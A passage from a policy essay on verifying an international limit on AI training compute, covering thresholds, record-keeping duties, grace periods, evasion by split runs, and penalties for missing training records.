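- Olmicro 2.7B: $9 \times 10^{22}$
- Olmo 3 32B: $1.1 \times 10^{24}$
- Marin 535B: $2.7 \times 10^{24}$

A threshold of $10^{25}$ operations would exempt all four. A threshold of $10^{24}$ would cover the last two, whose developers already keep good records.

If the agreement limits computing power, a threshold makes a missing record much stronger evidence of a violation, because only large runs can break the rule. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 models come from large runs and that these include all 200 violations. If records are missing for 5 percent of the 800 compliant models and for 190 of the 200 violations, then 40 innocent developers and 190 guilty ones lack a record. The chance that a missing record indicates a violation rises from 28 percent to 83 percent, even though developers keep records no better than before.

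The inspector still has to find out whether an undocumented model came from a large run. The model's weights don't show this reliably, but the developer's hardware can help. A university group with eight of the chips in Shavit's example would need about 40 years to perform $10^{25}$ operations. At the same speed per chip, the 1,024 chips Ai2 had for Olmo 3 would need about 113 days. The university group could therefore rebut an accusation with an equipment list and its bills for rented chips, while Ai2 would need its logs.

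Developers can also evade a threshold by splitting their work. Ten runs of $10^{24}$ operations, each continuing from the last, add up to a forbidden run, so the agreement should count the computation used to train a model and all the models it was built from. A threshold does little to enforce a ban on certain data, because fine-tuning a model on forbidden documents may take very little computing power.

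### Lighter duties for small runs

Small runs below the threshold could still have a simple record. One page would be enough:

- the hashes of the parent model or models, if any
- the names, versions and hashes of the datasets
- the code version, settings and random seed
- the dates, the number of chips and their type
- the hash of the final weights

Researchers already record some of this for their own purposes, including the snapshot hashes and Apertus's list of datasets. The developer of a fine-tuned model would be responsible only for its own part of the training history. If the parent model has no record, the inspector should turn to whoever trained the parent. Otherwise the presumption would apply to thousands of users who cannot rebut it.

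Grace periods would help with honest mistakes. A developer might have 30 days after a run to complete its file, and another 30 to report a crash or a lost disk. A loss that the developer reports before anyone asks is less suspicious than one that inspectors find, but a developer that reports a lost disk after every large run would warrant an inspection.

The agreement must also avoid penalizing developers for being open. An accuser could cite Marin's public notes about a ruined run and missing maths data, but would have no such notes from a secretive laboratory with the same problems. If every admitted gap counted against the developer, other laboratories would keep their notes private. Gaps that a developer discloses itself should therefore not trigger a presumption against the developer unless there is other evidence of a forbidden run.

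For the remaining cases, a separate penalty for poor records seems fairer than a presumed violation. The penalty could grow with the computing power the developer can't account for, so that a cheat couldn't get away with paying a small fine. A group that loses the log of a one-day run on eight chips might get a warning and a deadline for setting up backups. A company that can't explain three months on 10,000 chips might have to pay a large fine, deposit its future checkpoints with a third party and accept more frequent inspections. The inspectors could impose these penalties without finding that the developer trained a forbidden model.
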